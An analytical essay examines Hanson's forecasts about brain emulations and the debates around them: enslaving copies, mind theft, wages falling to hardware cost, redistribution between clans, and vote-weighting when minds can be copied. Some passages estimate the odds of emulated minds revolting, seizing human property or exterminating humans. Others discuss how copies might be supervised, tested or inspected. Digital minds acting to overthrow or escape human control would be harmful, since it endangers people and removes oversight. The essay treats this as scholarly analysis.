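An owner who doesn't know what a slave can do has to be careful with threats. If he threatens to execute everyone who falls short of what the top tenth produce, he must kill nine slaves in ten, as Caplan pointed out in a reply to Hanson. An owner of copies can find out what they can do by running a few dozen with their lives at stake, and then demand the same from all the others.

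Caplan's evidence about sympathy is much weaker. Caplan (2016) expects people to treat copies worse than they treat animals, and more like characters in a video game. He cites episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which people's attitudes change at once when they learn someone is a machine. A reader answered with a short story about a character who feels terrible guilt after damaging a robot that shrieks and bleeds. We can't tell from stories how people would treat a copy of their own sister. Caplan, who doubts that copies would be conscious, thinks his scenario would be a great outcome for humanity.

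In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson argues that because the first scans would destroy the brain, the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment as copies or die against their will. He pictures high earners volunteering in a world that forbids slavery. Mass slavery is therefore unlikely at first, though it could come later. In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson concedes that attitudes might change, and that if the law allowed slavery, one enslaved copy would be enough to fill a whole slave sector.

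He also writes that even where slavery was common, slaves were usually a minority, about 10 per cent of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, by the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016), corrected the American figure. Slaves made up at least 25 per cent of the population in Tennessee and as much as 57 per cent in South Carolina. Neither figure is much of a guide to an economy of copies. By Robin Hanson's own account, armies supplied most slaves, and slave populations usually dwindled between wars because raising children was too slow an investment. An owner of emulations could copy them without capturing anyone or waiting for children to grow up.

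Hanson's main argument is about motivation. Owners on galleys and cotton plantations controlled everything and enforced that control with pain. Owners of domestic and skilled slaves often left them some discretion and part of their earnings, and some let slaves choose their own work in return for a fixed payment. Hanson thinks looser arrangements suit complex jobs, where a resentful worker has many ways to do badly. He expects most copies to do complex work, so he thinks an investor would do as well holding a copy's ordinary debt as owning the copy.

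Caplan answers that the research on motivation covers workers who can quit. His counterexample is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked in fear of execution and produced a bomb quickly. This is one case, and it is hard to interpret because American scientists had already built a bomb without that threat, and Soviet spies had passed on some of the Americans' work.

Human owners would also struggle to supervise copies that run much faster than they do. Peter McCluskey, in a comment under Caplan's argument, imagined an owner who checks on the work once a day. Workers running at a thousand times human speed would experience nearly three years between checks, about as long as the longest sea voyages a few centuries ago. Owners could appoint other copies as overseers, but would then depend on those copies' loyalty. McCluskey expected that firms that gave their managers more freedom would outcompete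 firms under close human control.

Hanson also argues, in *My Caplan Turing Test*, that docility could be a top priority only if slaves rebelled often and did great damage. But either frequent rebellion or extreme docility would put slaves at a disadvantage against free workers. In the personality research he consulted, docility is part of a trait called passivity, which correlates most strongly with neuroticism, and neurotic people are less productive.

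The dilemma is weaker if owners want only moderate docility. Suppose that skill and docility are unrelated, that both follow a bell curve, and that an owner picks the person with the best combined score out of eight million. An owner who cares only about skill gets someone about 5.2 standard deviations above average in skill. An owner who weighs the two equally gets someone about 3.7 above average in each, and loses about 13 per cent of output at the earlier rate. But if docility counts for a little over a third as much as skill, the owner gets someone 4.9 above average in skill and 1.8 in docility, which is among the most docile 4 per cent of humanity, and loses only 3 per cent of output. Owners could therefore get a noticeably compliant workforce with little loss of output, but would lose a lot by insisting on one with no thoughts but its owners' wishes. Both losses would be larger if docile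 people also tend to be worse workers, as Hanson suspects.

In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan checked the claims on five randomly chosen pages of Hanson's book and judged Hanson "80% wrong". Hanson counted only 19 clear verdicts, of which 12, or 63 per cent, went against him. Six of those 12 depended on Caplan's belief that copies would be like robots. If those six are not counted as errors, Hanson's error rate by Caplan's own marking falls to about 31 per cent.

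### Would owning copies pay?

Hanson's book also argues against slavery on the grounds that low wages "remove most profits from slave ownership". An owner gains what a free worker would have earned above the cost of her keep, so if free copies earn almost nothing above their running costs, the owner gains almost nothing. A commenter on *The Future of Slavery* connected this with the economist Evsey Domar's model, in which forced labour is profitable where free workers are scarce and expensive.

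The totals can still be large. A million copies running at human speed for twelve hours a day would work about 4.4 billion hours a year and cost $4.4 billion to run at a dollar an hour. If free copies earn 10 per cent above running cost, an owner who keeps that margin collects about $440 million a year. If they earn only a tenth of one per cent above it, a figure the same reader used, he collects $4.4 million. Spending two cents an hour per copy on monitoring and punishment would leave him with $350 million in the first case and a loss of $83 million in the second.

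A bigger problem with Hanson's claim is that slave owners could own most of the workforce even if competition kept them from getting rich. Suppose slave labour costs $1.02 an hour, including monitoring, and free copies won't work for less than $1.10. Rival owners cut their prices towards $1.02, their profits disappear, and the free copies lose the work. The same process lets a slightly better lawyer take over a whole trade.

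The cost of each piece of work decides who gets it, and coercion could change how much a copy produces. If a free copy drafts one contract an hour, the comparison looks like this:

| Effect of coercion on output | Cost per contract from an enslaved copy | Cheaper than a free copy who wants $1.10? | Cheaper than a free copy who wants $1.001? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% lower | $1.13 | No | No |
| None | $1.02 | Yes | No |
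| 10% higher | $0.93 | Yes | Yes |

If coercion lowers output as much as Hanson's reading of the research suggests, free copies keep the work. If it has no effect, they keep it only by living on almost nothing. If it raises output by 10 per cent, they lose the work even when they earn only enough to cover their running costs. In that last case, with contracts selling at about $1, the owner of a million copies would make some $350 million a year. Low wages would not reduce that profit, because it would come from extra work. Hanson's point about wages therefore settles the dispute only if he is also right about motivation.

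Customers and courts could favour free labour over slave labour where the price gap is small. A commenter on Hanson's post imagined buyers choosing between a slave-made product at $100 and a free-made one at $101, and thought they would easily choose the free-made one. A modest fine would have the same effect. Offsetting a gap of 8 or 10 per cent would take a much firmer law.

An owner might not need to inflict pain or choose unusually docile people to copy. The owner could save an emulated worker's state on a morning when she feels rested and keen, start every copy from that moment, and end each one after an hour, before resentment builds. This works only for tasks that a copy can finish without learning much, since each new copy lacks the experience of the ones before it.

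### Stolen copies

Someone who wanted to use copies in this way but couldn't find a willing original might commit *mind theft*, which means copying an emulation without permission and running the result in secret. In 1994 Hanson warned that if pirates stole one copy of a person, millions of copies might be tortured into slavery in "various hidden corners".

Thieves would have good reason to steal an emulation. They pay nothing for the scan or the training, so they can undercut the clan that paid for both. They can also question the stolen copy about its clan's secrets. To learn what would persuade the clan to sign a bad contract, they can try one argument after another on the copy, restarting it each time it refuses.

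Every copy contains everything a thief wants, so large clans would be the most exposed to theft. If each copy independently had a one-in-ten-million chance of being stolen each year, a clan of a million copies would have about a 10 per cent chance of losing at least one in a year, and a clan of a billion would lose about a hundred a year on average.

Hanson expects copies to spend heavily on protection. His 1994 essay imagined bodies whose skulls self-destruct if anyone breaks in, and people who refuse to travel as data without strong encryption. His book relies on provably secure operating systems and on designs that limit what each part of a system can do. Caplan asked why computer viruses wouldn't trouble copies as germs trouble people. Provably secure systems would be better protected than most software is now, but a technician with legitimate access could still be bribed.

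The market for stolen labour would have some limits, because people could recognise some of the copies. Hanson expects everyone to know the leading clans by a single name, such as "John", so people might ask questions about an extra John in a hospital. Stolen copies would be harder to detect if they wrote software, since people couldn't tell as easily who had written it.

Theft would also make trust harder. Copies may have more conscious control over their faces than people do, which would make their lies harder to spot, and torture would leave no mark on a body. Hanson expects copies to rely heavily on their own clans, and to agree to spend time in simulations they can't tell from reality, partly so that others can test them. A copy in a strange situation would suspect a test and behave loyally. This would reassure an honest employer, but a thief could exploit this habit by presenting captivity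 as another test.

Hanson allows that some copies would let anybody copy and run them. One capable person who did this could undercut every clan that insisted on being asked, at least in work she could do well. Laws requiring consent would therefore stop protecting the wages of people who wanted to bargain once someone talented gave unlimited consent.

### What such a population would want from its institutions

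Hanson expects copies to lean towards values he associates with farming societies. Compared with people in rich countries today, they would care more about honour, order, hierarchy, religion and work, and less about sharing, consensus, leisure and variety. He attributes this partly to poverty. Caplan objected that income and conservatism are almost uncorrelated among people today, and that the rich tend to be more liberal on social questions but more conservative on economic ones. Hanson replied that he meant cultural differences between rich and poor nations.

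The argument from poverty is weaker than the argument from selection. The originals would mostly be successful people, many of them raised in comfort, and their copies would keep the values they had when scanned. Selection would make more copies of people who already like order and long hours, so no one's values would have to change.

These values would affect the safety of ordinary humans. Caplan expects people to remain in charge of politics and business as long as copies are like robots. If copies were like humans, he would expect terrible conflict, because they would live through many generations in one calendar year. He calculated that if copies had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property in each generation, the chance would be about 40 per cent a year, which assumes about a hundred generations a year. At a thousand times human speed and twenty-five years to a generation, there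 would be forty, and the chance would be about 18 per cent. Hanson, commenting on a post by Caplan (2016) about a debate between them, put the chance that copies would exterminate humanity within a year at 30 per cent at most.

Caplan and Hanson disagree about how to prevent a revolt by the copies. Caplan would have humans own docile copies. Hanson argued in 1994 that treating uploads as property might be especially unwise, because slaves and other segregated classes have often rebelled. He argued that the best way to keep the peace was to let uploads live, work and trade among ordinary people. If owners followed Caplan's plan and misjudged how docile their copies were, they would create the segregated class that worried Hanson.

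Consent would not remove the political difficulty. People the market picked for being able to end a copy of themselves without regret would probably see little need for a law against ending copies. People happy with a twelve-hour day would have little reason to campaign for a shorter one. Some ordinary humans, including those who refused copying on such terms, might still want laws on both, but the copies would far outnumber them.

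## Wages, wealth and class among copies and ordinary humans

In Hanson's scenario, copies do nearly all the work, but much of the money could go to whoever owns the hardware and the loans. A copy that earns just enough to keep running has nothing left after paying for its hardware, and an ordinary human who can't compete with copies earns almost nothing from work.

### Why pay falls towards the cost of hardware

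Factories can make machines much faster than families can raise workers. In a talk on his book, Hanson explained that extra machines are of little use without extra people to work with them, so the world economy has grown mainly by improving its machines. Emulation would let factories make the workers too. Pay in every occupation would then fall, like the contract lawyer's, towards a *subsistence wage*, which just covers a copy's hardware, energy and cooling.

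Ordinary people's wages might rise before they fell, so a pay rise would not show that their wages were safe. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models an economy in which computers take over jobs one after another. While computers do only a few jobs, they make people in the remaining jobs more productive, and wages rise. Once computers do most jobs, competition from them can lower wages more than the added productivity raises them, and wages can then fall as fast as computer prices.

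A copy's pay can't stay below its running cost for long, because nobody would finance more copies. Biological workers' wages have no such floor. If copies do an hour's work for a dollar, an equally productive human earns $12 for a twelve-hour day, which is too little to live on in a rich country. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a related argument that wages could fall because artificial workers might multiply faster than the machinery they need. In the long run, they would also run short of land and energy, which investment can't expand. Better technology could hold wages up for a while, but the article considers it highly plausible that human wages would eventually fall below what people need to survive.

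A copy's running cost also depends on how many other copies are competing for hardware. Zhu (2026) describes AI agents as turning computing hardware into mental labour, so the hardware market limits what people can earn at the same tasks. The same reasoning applies to emulations. Suppose the hardware for one copy costs 20 cents an hour to build and run, but factories have made only enough for a few million copies, whose work is worth $5 an hour. Employers and lenders will bid the rent up to nearly $5. The copies then pay almost all of their $5 wage in rent, and the hardware owners make about $4.80 an hour. As factories catch up, both rent and pay fall towards 20 cents. Copies could therefore be living at subsistence well before their wages fell.

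Hanson estimates that wages would be within a factor of four of hardware cost by the time there were about 1,000 scans and about 1,000 useful adjustments to emulated minds, because employers could then choose from up to a million combinations of person and adjustment. If hardware cost a dollar an hour, pay would be below $4. This is a guess about a market that doesn't exist, and the range is wide. A copy earning $4 an hour could pay for twelve hours of hardware with three hours of work.

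### How comfortable the copies would be

The Bayesian Investor review read Hanson's book as hinting that wages would settle 50 per cent above subsistence, far more than the 10 per cent in the reply. *Boost For Being Best*, Hanson's draft passage for the revised edition, calculates one part of the margin above subsistence, the part a clan can earn by being the best in the world at its job. Among ten billion people whose ability follows a bell curve, the best is on average about 0.15 standard deviations ahead of the second best. Using today's distribution of wages, Hanson infers that the best person at a task is four to five times as productive as the median person, but only a little over 3 per cent more productive than the runner-up. The best clan could therefore take about 20 minutes' more leisure a day and still match its closest rival.

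Hanson calls this an underestimate. Over eleven years, each of the world's five richest people was on average about 10 per cent richer than the next. If copies' incomes were spaced like that, the best could take an extra hour of leisure a day. The two leading clans could also agree not to undercut each other and compete only with the third, which would give the first clan 30 extra minutes a day and the second 10. His overall range is two to six extra minutes of leisure for each hour worked, or 3 to 10 per cent, on top of the breaks that make copies more productive.

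These gains would go to the clan, which might not spend them on its working members. A commenter on Hanson's post raised this point, and Hanson agreed that it isn't obvious what clans would do with the money.

Even copies that earn only enough to keep running might not seem poor to us. They need never be hungry or ill, and a beautiful virtual house costs almost nothing to run. The Bayesian Investor review suggests we could just as well call them rich people with high living expenses. However, they can't keep running for long without work.

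Savings could change that quickly. A copy that worked for fifty years of its own experience at a thousand times human speed would finish in eighteen days. If it saved a margin of 10 per cent, its savings without interest would buy five more years of experience at any speed, because each hour it experiences costs the same. But if savings doubled every month, as Hanson expects the economy to, the interest alone would pay to run the retired copy at about sixty times human speed for as long as the boom lasted. Even a 1 per cent margin would pay for six times human speed. Being able to keep their savings would therefore matter more to copies than whether the margin was 1 or 10 per cent. A copy that still owed money for its scan and training would have no savings to retire on.

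### Labour's share of income

Even if each copy earns little, the total wage bill can be large. Hanson noted in 1994 that when wages fall, employers use more labour and less of other forms of capital, so low-wage copies would work with fewer computer aids than people do. Suppose a firm spends $70 on workers and $30 on machines, and wages then fall by 90 per cent. If the firm then uses twenty times as many hours of work, its wage bill rises to $140. If it also raises its spending on machines to $40, labour's share of its costs rises from 70 to 78 per cent. If it instead uses only five times as many hours and still spends $30 on machines, labour's share falls to 54 per cent.

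A rising labour share would do little for the copies, who would pass nearly all their wages to their lenders and the owners of their hardware. A statistician could count the money as wages, because copies earn it, or as income from capital, because by Zhu's reasoning whatever produces the work is hardware. Labour would receive most of the economy's income by the first method and almost none by the second.

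### Clans, fortunes and speeds

Skill earns a copy almost no extra pay, so wages would vary little. But in *Em Redistribution*, a post from shortly before his book came out, Hanson expects clans to differ enormously in size, resources and respect.

Wealth could become far more unequal than pay. Large fortunes roughly follow a power law, with a power of about 1.4 today, so fortunes above $10 billion are about 25 times rarer than fortunes above $1 billion. In *The Future of Inequality*, Hanson expects much longer lives to lower the power to one, which would make the larger fortunes only ten times rarer. Death now stops most fortunes from growing and divides them among heirs. A fortune that grows 2 percentage points a year faster than the average pulls ahead of it by a factor of 2.7 in fifty years, but by a factor of 20,000 in five hundred.

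Hanson's slides forecast that the largest holder would own about 3 per cent of all wealth, compared with 0.02 per cent when he made them. The power law gives similar numbers. If a trillion holders followed it exactly at a power of one, the largest would own about 3.5 per cent. At a power of 1.4, the largest among 8 billion would own about 0.04 per cent. The forecast therefore depends mostly on whether longer lives would change the power that much, which nobody can yet observe. Some foundations have outlived their founders by generations without coming near 3 per cent of the world's wealth, but their managers change, whereas an emulated owner could stay in charge. A commenter on Hanson's post wrote that the Ford Foundation doesn't use Henry Ford's money to promote his values.

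Differences in speed would be more visible than differences in wealth. In his talk, Hanson put the typical copy at about a thousand times human speed, the fastest at a million times, and the slowest at perhaps a billionth of human speed. A copy running at ten thousand times human speed earns no more per hour of its own experience than one running at a thousand, but somebody has to spend ten times as much on it per calendar day. If the two argue for ten minutes as the slower copy experiences it, the faster one has a hundred minutes to think.

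Hanson expects copies to cluster at a few speeds so that they can work together, and he calls the result a "class hierarchy". Fast copies would have more wealth behind them and win more arguments, and their greater abilities would be hard to deny. Distance would reinforce the classes, because signals take time to travel. Copies running at sixteen times human speed would notice a delay if they were more than about a thousand kilometres apart. That limit shrinks as speed rises, to about 16 kilometres at a thousand times human speed and 16 metres at a million, so the fastest copies could talk naturally only to others in the same building.

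This hierarchy differs from one based on birth or talent, because identical minds could be at the top and the bottom. A clan might run its senior managers fast and its retired members very slowly. Hanson compares the slowest copies to ghosts, because they know little of what is going on and can hardly affect it. They would also be easy to cheat, since a copy running at a thousandth of human speed would experience a calendar year as less than nine hours, and the company running it could neglect it for months before the copy noticed. People also disagree about whether fast copies should have more votes.

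### Ordinary humans as owners

In a talk, Hanson says he expects ordinary humans to retire all at once. They start out owning all the capital, and if it doubles every month they become very rich as a group. But those who own nothing except their ability to work, and have no insurance or other claim on others' wealth, will "be out of money and starve". For people who live on their wages, this contradicts Hanson's summary of his book, which says that human lives "don't change greatly" in this era.

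Hanson's 1994 essay argues that almost everybody could still gain. Copying lowers the market value of ordinary people's skills but raises the total value of all wealth, including land, companies and the copies' own skills. If most people held every kind of wealth in about the same proportions, including shares in the firms that lend to copies, their investments would gain more than their wages lost. The heavily copied might have less wealth per copy, but Hanson says they would not mind, since they chose to have many poorer copies, as parents choose to spend money on children. This reasoning applies to the original who made the choice, but a copy made after wages had fallen starts with low pay and has only inherited the original's agreement to it.

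Ordinary people need diversified assets to gain from brain emulation, but many have most of their savings in one house, which Hanson blames partly on tax law. He suggested letting people sell a fraction of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. However, the most valuable firms might be privately held, so the funds might not be able to buy shares in them. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that imaging one human brain would cost on the order of $100 billion today, so large firms or governments would probably own the first emulations.

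Copies must also repay their loans, since the repayments would provide much of investors' income. Hanson suggested that investors could lend to a whole copy family, making its members responsible for each other's debts. A law that let copies abandon their debts would protect them from something close to slavery, but it would also cut the income on which ordinary humans are supposed to retire.

Finally, the law must keep protecting human property after humans have stopped being useful.

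How much a person needs to own depends on how fast the economy grows. The table assumes that savings grow as fast as the economy, prices don't change, and a person wants to live on $100 a month without running down their savings. The last column multiplies the savings each person needs by 8 billion people.

| The economy doubles every | Savings each person needs | Cost for everybody |
|---|---|---|
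| Month | $100 | $0.8 trillion |
| Year | about $1,700 | about $13 trillion |
| Fifteen years, as now | about $26,000 | about $207 trillion |

If Hanson is right about monthly doubling, a gift worth less than 1 per cent of today's annual world output would keep every person alive, and twice that sum would soon make them rich. Someone who invests $90 and spends $100 a month runs out in the fourth month, while someone who invests $200 and spends the same has about $400,000 after a year. The gift would have to come early, though. A reader commenting under Hanson's post expected laws on transfers to take time to pass and more time to deliver anything, while people without investments quickly became destitute.

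If growth is slower, the gift becomes expensive. In Econlib's *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan says the world economy will never double in a year, let alone a month, because of too many political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks. With slower growth, wages would also fall more slowly and people would have more time to prepare.

Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, imagined most humans as "idle rentiers" living on meagre savings or subsidies. *Superintelligence 18*, a post for an online reading group on the book, doubts this and argues that people would do quite well if they had some investments, kept most of their property and didn't multiply too fast. That is right about people with investments, but it hardly addresses those who have none when their wages disappear.

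### Hanson and Hughes on who should pay whom

The bioethicist James Hughes attacked Hanson's essay in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), calling its future a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson came across the passage in 2006, and the two debated it that spring on the mailing list of the World Transhumanist Association, a group that favours using technology to enhance people.

Hughes thought most people would not believe they would gain from a boom that made their skills worthless, and that they would ban emulation unless someone offered them something better. He wanted to tax the wealthy, whether humans or copies, to keep society roughly equal, and to guarantee a basic income because it would reach more people than share ownership. He wanted the state to slow the economy if it started doubling every couple of weeks. He asked whether Hanson had in mind giving everybody in rich and poor countries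 shares in a mutual fund, and said he would welcome that.

Hanson replied that his essay was a forecast and that light regulation was only its starting point. He had already suggested taxing copies and giving the proceeds to those who lose out, but he warned in a footnote that, if each copy is counted separately, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich. So he asked which groups Hughes wanted to take from and which he wanted to give to. People would be human or copy, rich or poor, and copied many times or few, which makes eight classes.

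He showed several ways to decide who is poor. The members of a huge clan have the least money each, but their clan may be one of the richest. Many humans have far more money than any copy but less relative to what they need to live. A human with a rare talent might earn good wages but own almost nothing. One could also say that the poorest are the copies a policy prevents from existing. Hughes answered that "Rich to Poor will do nicely", whatever people's number or form, and that he didn't have to settle these cases before wanting a roughly equal society.

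If clan A has a million copies with $1,000 each and clan B has ten copies with $1 million each, clan A has 100 times as much wealth in total, but each copy in clan B is 1,000 times richer than a copy in clan A.

| | Clan A | Clan B |
|---|---|---|
| Total wealth of the clan | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Wealth per copy now | $1,000 | $1 million |
| Wealth per copy if all copies become equal | about $1,010 | about $1,010 |
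| Wealth per copy if the two clans become equal | $505 | $50.5 million |

A tax from rich copies to poor copies moves money from clan B, whose members have $1 million each, to clan A, whose members have $1,000 each. It takes nearly everything from each member of B and gives each member of A about $10. A tax from rich clans to poor clans moves money from A to B instead, because A has more wealth in total.

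Hughes admitted that this was "a really serious problem", because democracy assumes separate individuals and a clan might count as one very rich person or a vast number of very poor ones. Hanson leaned towards counting each copy separately, since copies diverge quickly. In a later post, he wrote that most humans who made copies would make only a few and leave them well off, while the most successful would have large clans living near subsistence. If each copy counts separately, transfers based on individual income would therefore go from ordinary humans to copies, and from the descendants of less successful humans to those of more successful ones.

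Living costs also complicate the comparison. In the debate, Hanson supposed that running a copy might cost $1 a year, so a member of clan A could live for a thousand years on its $1,000, while a human with the same sum might last a month or two. He thought humans' higher living costs should be taken into account, but much less if the human could become a copy and refused. Hughes accepted similar reasoning about people who turn down a cure for a disability. In a later post, Hanson added that an aid system might encourage or even require recipients to become copies because copies are cheaper to support. As long as scanning destroys the brain, that would mean telling a hungry person to give up their body to get help, and many people would reject it.

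If people can copy themselves freely, a basic income higher than the cost of running a copy would reward them for making more. At a dollar an hour, running a copy day and night costs about $8,800 a year, so if every copy received $10,000, anybody could gain $1,200 a year from each new copy without working. The state could pay the income only to originals or limit copying. In a comment on *Superintelligence 18*, a reader proposed paying one basic income to each "citizen unit", a person and all their copies, so that a unit of a billion receives no more than a unit of one. Other readers asked how a member who had changed a great deal, or was being abused, could leave the unit. If leaving brings a new income, units have a reason to split, so the proposal includes a yearly quota on departures.

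Hughes also wanted to regulate work directly, for example with a fifty-hour week and a rule that copies spend at least 30 per cent of their computing time on themselves. That rule would raise the cost of each working hour by about 43 per cent, enough for copies who followed it to lose work to clans that ignored it. Hanson illustrated the temptation to evade a legal minimum wage with an upload called John Smith, who needs 10,000 workers. If the law sets pay at $100 a year and hardware costs $1 per copy, Smith can pay $1 million, or he can secretly make 10,000 copies of himself, who would not complain, for $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers. Hanson doubted that regulation could raise copies' pay to more than about ten times the unregulated level.

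Hughes replied that people already evade labour laws, which is a reason to enforce them better, and that new technology would make enforcement cheaper. But he agreed that such rules would need global governance, or the work would move to places without them. They also disagreed about people who don't exist yet. Hughes thought only existing people have rights, so preventing copies harms nobody. Hanson thought creating lives worth living is good, which counts against any policy that raises wages by keeping most copies from existing.

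The debate ended without agreement on a policy, although the two men's views were closer than their tone suggested. In *Fuller on Age of Em*, Hanson agreed that it was fair to describe him as open about how redistribution might work and willing to count copies' welfare too.

Hanson's forecast of what governments would do is more doubtful. He notes that governments today mostly tax rich households to help poor ones, and rarely take from large families, cities or nations to help small ones. He therefore expects copies to leave differences in clan size alone, and to do little about differences in pay because the pay gaps would be small. Readers objected that income taxes apply to individuals and ignore the average income of a person's wider family, so current tax policy may be a poor guide to how clans would be treated.

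### Would copies leave human property alone?

Hanson compares retired humans with today's pensioners. Nobody proposes killing pensioners for their savings, and he thinks affection is only part of the reason. Workers and pensioners also rely on the same laws and institutions, so an attack on one group's property would threaten everybody's. In his 1994 essay, he asks why short people don't rise up and kill tall people, and answers that they know blond people might be next and that some of their best friends are tall. His plan to integrate copies into ordinary society follows from this reasoning. In his talk, he added that copies created despite human opposition might feel less grateful to humans.

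Caplan objects on Econlib that the two groups would not stay mixed. He argues that within a few of their own generations, copies would have a separate identity and friends, which could lead to "plausibly genocidal" conflict. They would vastly outnumber humans, who would own most of the wealth and contribute nothing to the economy. Hanson's own account of how fast copies would run strengthens this objection, because few copies that live through years in one human day would have human friends in the ordinary sense. Today's pensioners, by contrast, are the parents and former colleagues of people who work.

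The argument from shared institutions is stronger, but governments have often confiscated the property of foreigners or a minority while still enforcing everyone else's contracts. Copies could do the same to biological humans, who would be easy to define in law. Rich clans might resist, because a government that can cancel the claims of one group of lenders can cancel theirs too, but copies with no savings would have little to lose.

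Leaving ordinary humans alone could become very cheap for copies. If the economy doubled every month for a year, it would be about 4,000 times its present size, and giving 8 billion humans $50,000 each would cost about 0.1 per cent of a year's output at that size. Copies might pay this to avoid a conflict, but they would have a much stronger reason to act against humans who also insisted on keeping most of the capital.

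Copies could take human wealth through taxes, without a revolt. That wealth would consist mostly of investments in the copies' economy, and a comment under Hanson's post pointed out that taxes on those investments could change very quickly. If the law treated each copy as a poor individual, ordinary redistribution would send money from humans to copies. A legislature running at a thousand times human speed could debate such a tax for what felt like months and pass it within a few hours of human time.

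## Voting and representation when people can copy themselves

Whether copies could legally tax away the wealth of ordinary humans depends on who may vote and how votes are counted. Most democracies give each adult citizen one vote, which works partly because nobody can make voters quickly. Producing a new voter takes a pregnancy and about eighteen years of upbringing, and the child may grow up to disagree with both parents. A clan of copies could make a new adult in moments, and that adult would start out agreeing with the clan.

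### What democracy is supposed to achieve

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked readers of the forum Less Wrong how democracy might work in Hanson's scenario. His post, *Ideas wanted*, lists the benefits people claim for democracy, though he doesn't claim that real democracies achieve them. According to the list, democracy gives the government legitimacy, treats people fairly by giving each person one vote, and aligns the interests of rulers with those of the ruled. It is stable because powerful groups can win power without overthrowing the system. It lets ideas about government compete, and it can survive without coercive measures such as limits on free speech. It often leads to market economies and welfare states, and it stops any one group from holding power indefinitely.

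Copying does little harm to free speech or the competition of ideas, because neither depends on counting people. Markets are a premise of Hanson's scenario. Welfare states would struggle, since a basic income would reward people for copying themselves.

The other benefits of voting depend on how voters are counted. People can't have equal votes until they agree on what one person is. Losers accept an election as legitimate only if they think the winners' voters were real. Rulers have to please the ruled only if the ruled can vote, and powerful groups have no reason to respect elections they can never win. Power changes hands partly because old voters die and young ones disagree with them, but a clan can restart repeatedly from the same backup and keep much the same opinions each time.

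### One copy, one vote

Suppose a city has a million voters and gives every copy a vote. A clan could outvote all of them by making 1,000,001 copies and running them at a thousandth of human speed, which costs about as much as running a thousand copies at full speed. At a dollar an hour for each full-speed copy, running them for all of election day costs $24,000. Each slow copy experiences that day as 86 seconds, which is enough time to mark a ballot for a candidate it already supported.

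The trick works with copies of any speed because an hour of experience costs the same at every speed. A copy that needs one minute to vote costs less than two cents. A thousand full-speed computers, each starting a new voter every minute, could produce 1.44 million votes in a day. Other clans would do the same, and whoever spent the most on hardware would win the election. Hanson also expects that copies might allow the sale of votes, in which case competition would push the price of a vote down to the cost of making a voter.

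Hanson concludes that one copy, one vote "works badly". Philosophers and lawyers have raised the same problem. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel imagined a "fission-fusion monster" that is one person on Monday, a thousand duplicates on Tuesday, and one person again on Wednesday, with the memories of all thousand. If each duplicate gets a vote, the monster can divide before an election and choose the winner. Hanson assumes nobody can redesign minds in the way that merging them would require, but a clan could simply end the extra voters after the election, as it ends spurs after an hour's work.

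In *robot rights rule* (2015), the law professor Ryan Calo asked which right society should take from a sentient machine that can copy itself: "the fundamental right to copy, or the deep, democratic right to participate". Bostrom and Shulman argue similarly in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

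A waiting period might seem a milder remedy, but the clan could get through it by running its copies slowly. A reader of *Ideas wanted* suggested giving new copies the vote only after they have had time to diverge from the original, much as children wait eighteen years. At a thousandth of human speed, a copy costs less than $9 a year, so all 1,000,001 could wait eighteen calendar years for about $158 million.

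If the law required eighteen years of experience, the same copies would cost about $158 billion at any speed. The requirement would stop a clan from creating idle voters, but it would barely delay a clan whose copies work. Their wages would cover the cost, and the wait would last less than a week at a thousand times human speed. Calo asked in The Boston Globe's *robots need civil rights too* (2017) whether a robot born with an adult mind must wait 35 years to run for president. A copy running at a thousand times human speed would live through 35 years in 13 days.

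Waiting also doesn't guarantee that copies will disagree with one another. Readers of Armstrong's post objected that a clan could fake whatever differences the rules required, or choose to stay alike. One added that if the government decided how copies must differ to make them vote differently, it might as well set the policy itself.

### Votes in proportion to speed

Hanson thinks a city could instead weight votes by speed. A copy running at ten times human speed would get ten votes, and one running at a thousandth of human speed would get a thousandth of a vote. Besides preventing fraud, this would give more votes to copies that live with a government's decisions for longer, since a four-year government lasts forty years for a copy at ten times human speed. The city's million slow copies would have about 1,000 votes between them and would lose.

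Running costs are proportional to speed too. If the speeds of all a clan's copies add up to *S*, and an hour at human speed costs *c*, the clan has *S* votes and spends *c* × *S* an hour, so:

votes = spending on hardware ÷ *c*

At a price of a dollar an hour, a clan gets one vote for every dollar an hour it spends on running minds, whether it runs one fast copy or a thousand slow ones. Dividing the same spending among more copies gains it no votes, but clans that spend more get more votes. A commenter under *Ideas wanted* described this as "more power to rich people". Another replied that money already buys influence in many ways, and that buying speed is unlikely to be the cheapest.

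An extra vote costs about $35,000 if officials average speed over a four-year term, but $24 if they measure it only on election day.

Votes would go to the copies that employers hire, roughly in proportion to each clan's total pay, so this would not quite be government by the rich. Owning factories or the hardware that minds run on would bring no votes. But an employer choosing between two equally good clans could hire the one whose politics it preferred, and so buy votes with a payroll it needed anyway.

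If votes were weighted by running speed, retired copies would lose most of their influence. A thousand of them running at a thousandth of human speed would have one vote between them, even though they depend on the law to protect their savings. Biological humans, who can't speed up, would have less influence than under a rule of one vote per copy. Against a trillion copies running at a thousand times human speed, 8 billion humans would have 0.0008 per cent of the votes.

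Hanson warns that speed-weighted voting needs "intrusive monitoring". Officials would have to know how fast each mind had run over the whole term. A clan might register the same copy at two addresses, or claim votes for a computer running a crude imitation of a person. Inspectors would need access to running minds to catch this fraud, and anyone with that access might steal a copy.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital mind could inspect a private computer, report only whether anything illegal is going on, and then discard its memories of the inspection. Everyone could check the mind's source code beforehand. Checking the code wouldn't work if the inspector were an emulated human, because nobody can read a person's loyalties from a map of their neurons. People would have to test copies of the inspector instead.

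Speed-weighted voting would at least require narrower monitoring than a ban on copying. To enforce a ban, officials must find hidden computers. Under speed-weighted voting, anyone who hides a copy loses its votes, so officials need to inspect only the minds for which somebody claims votes.

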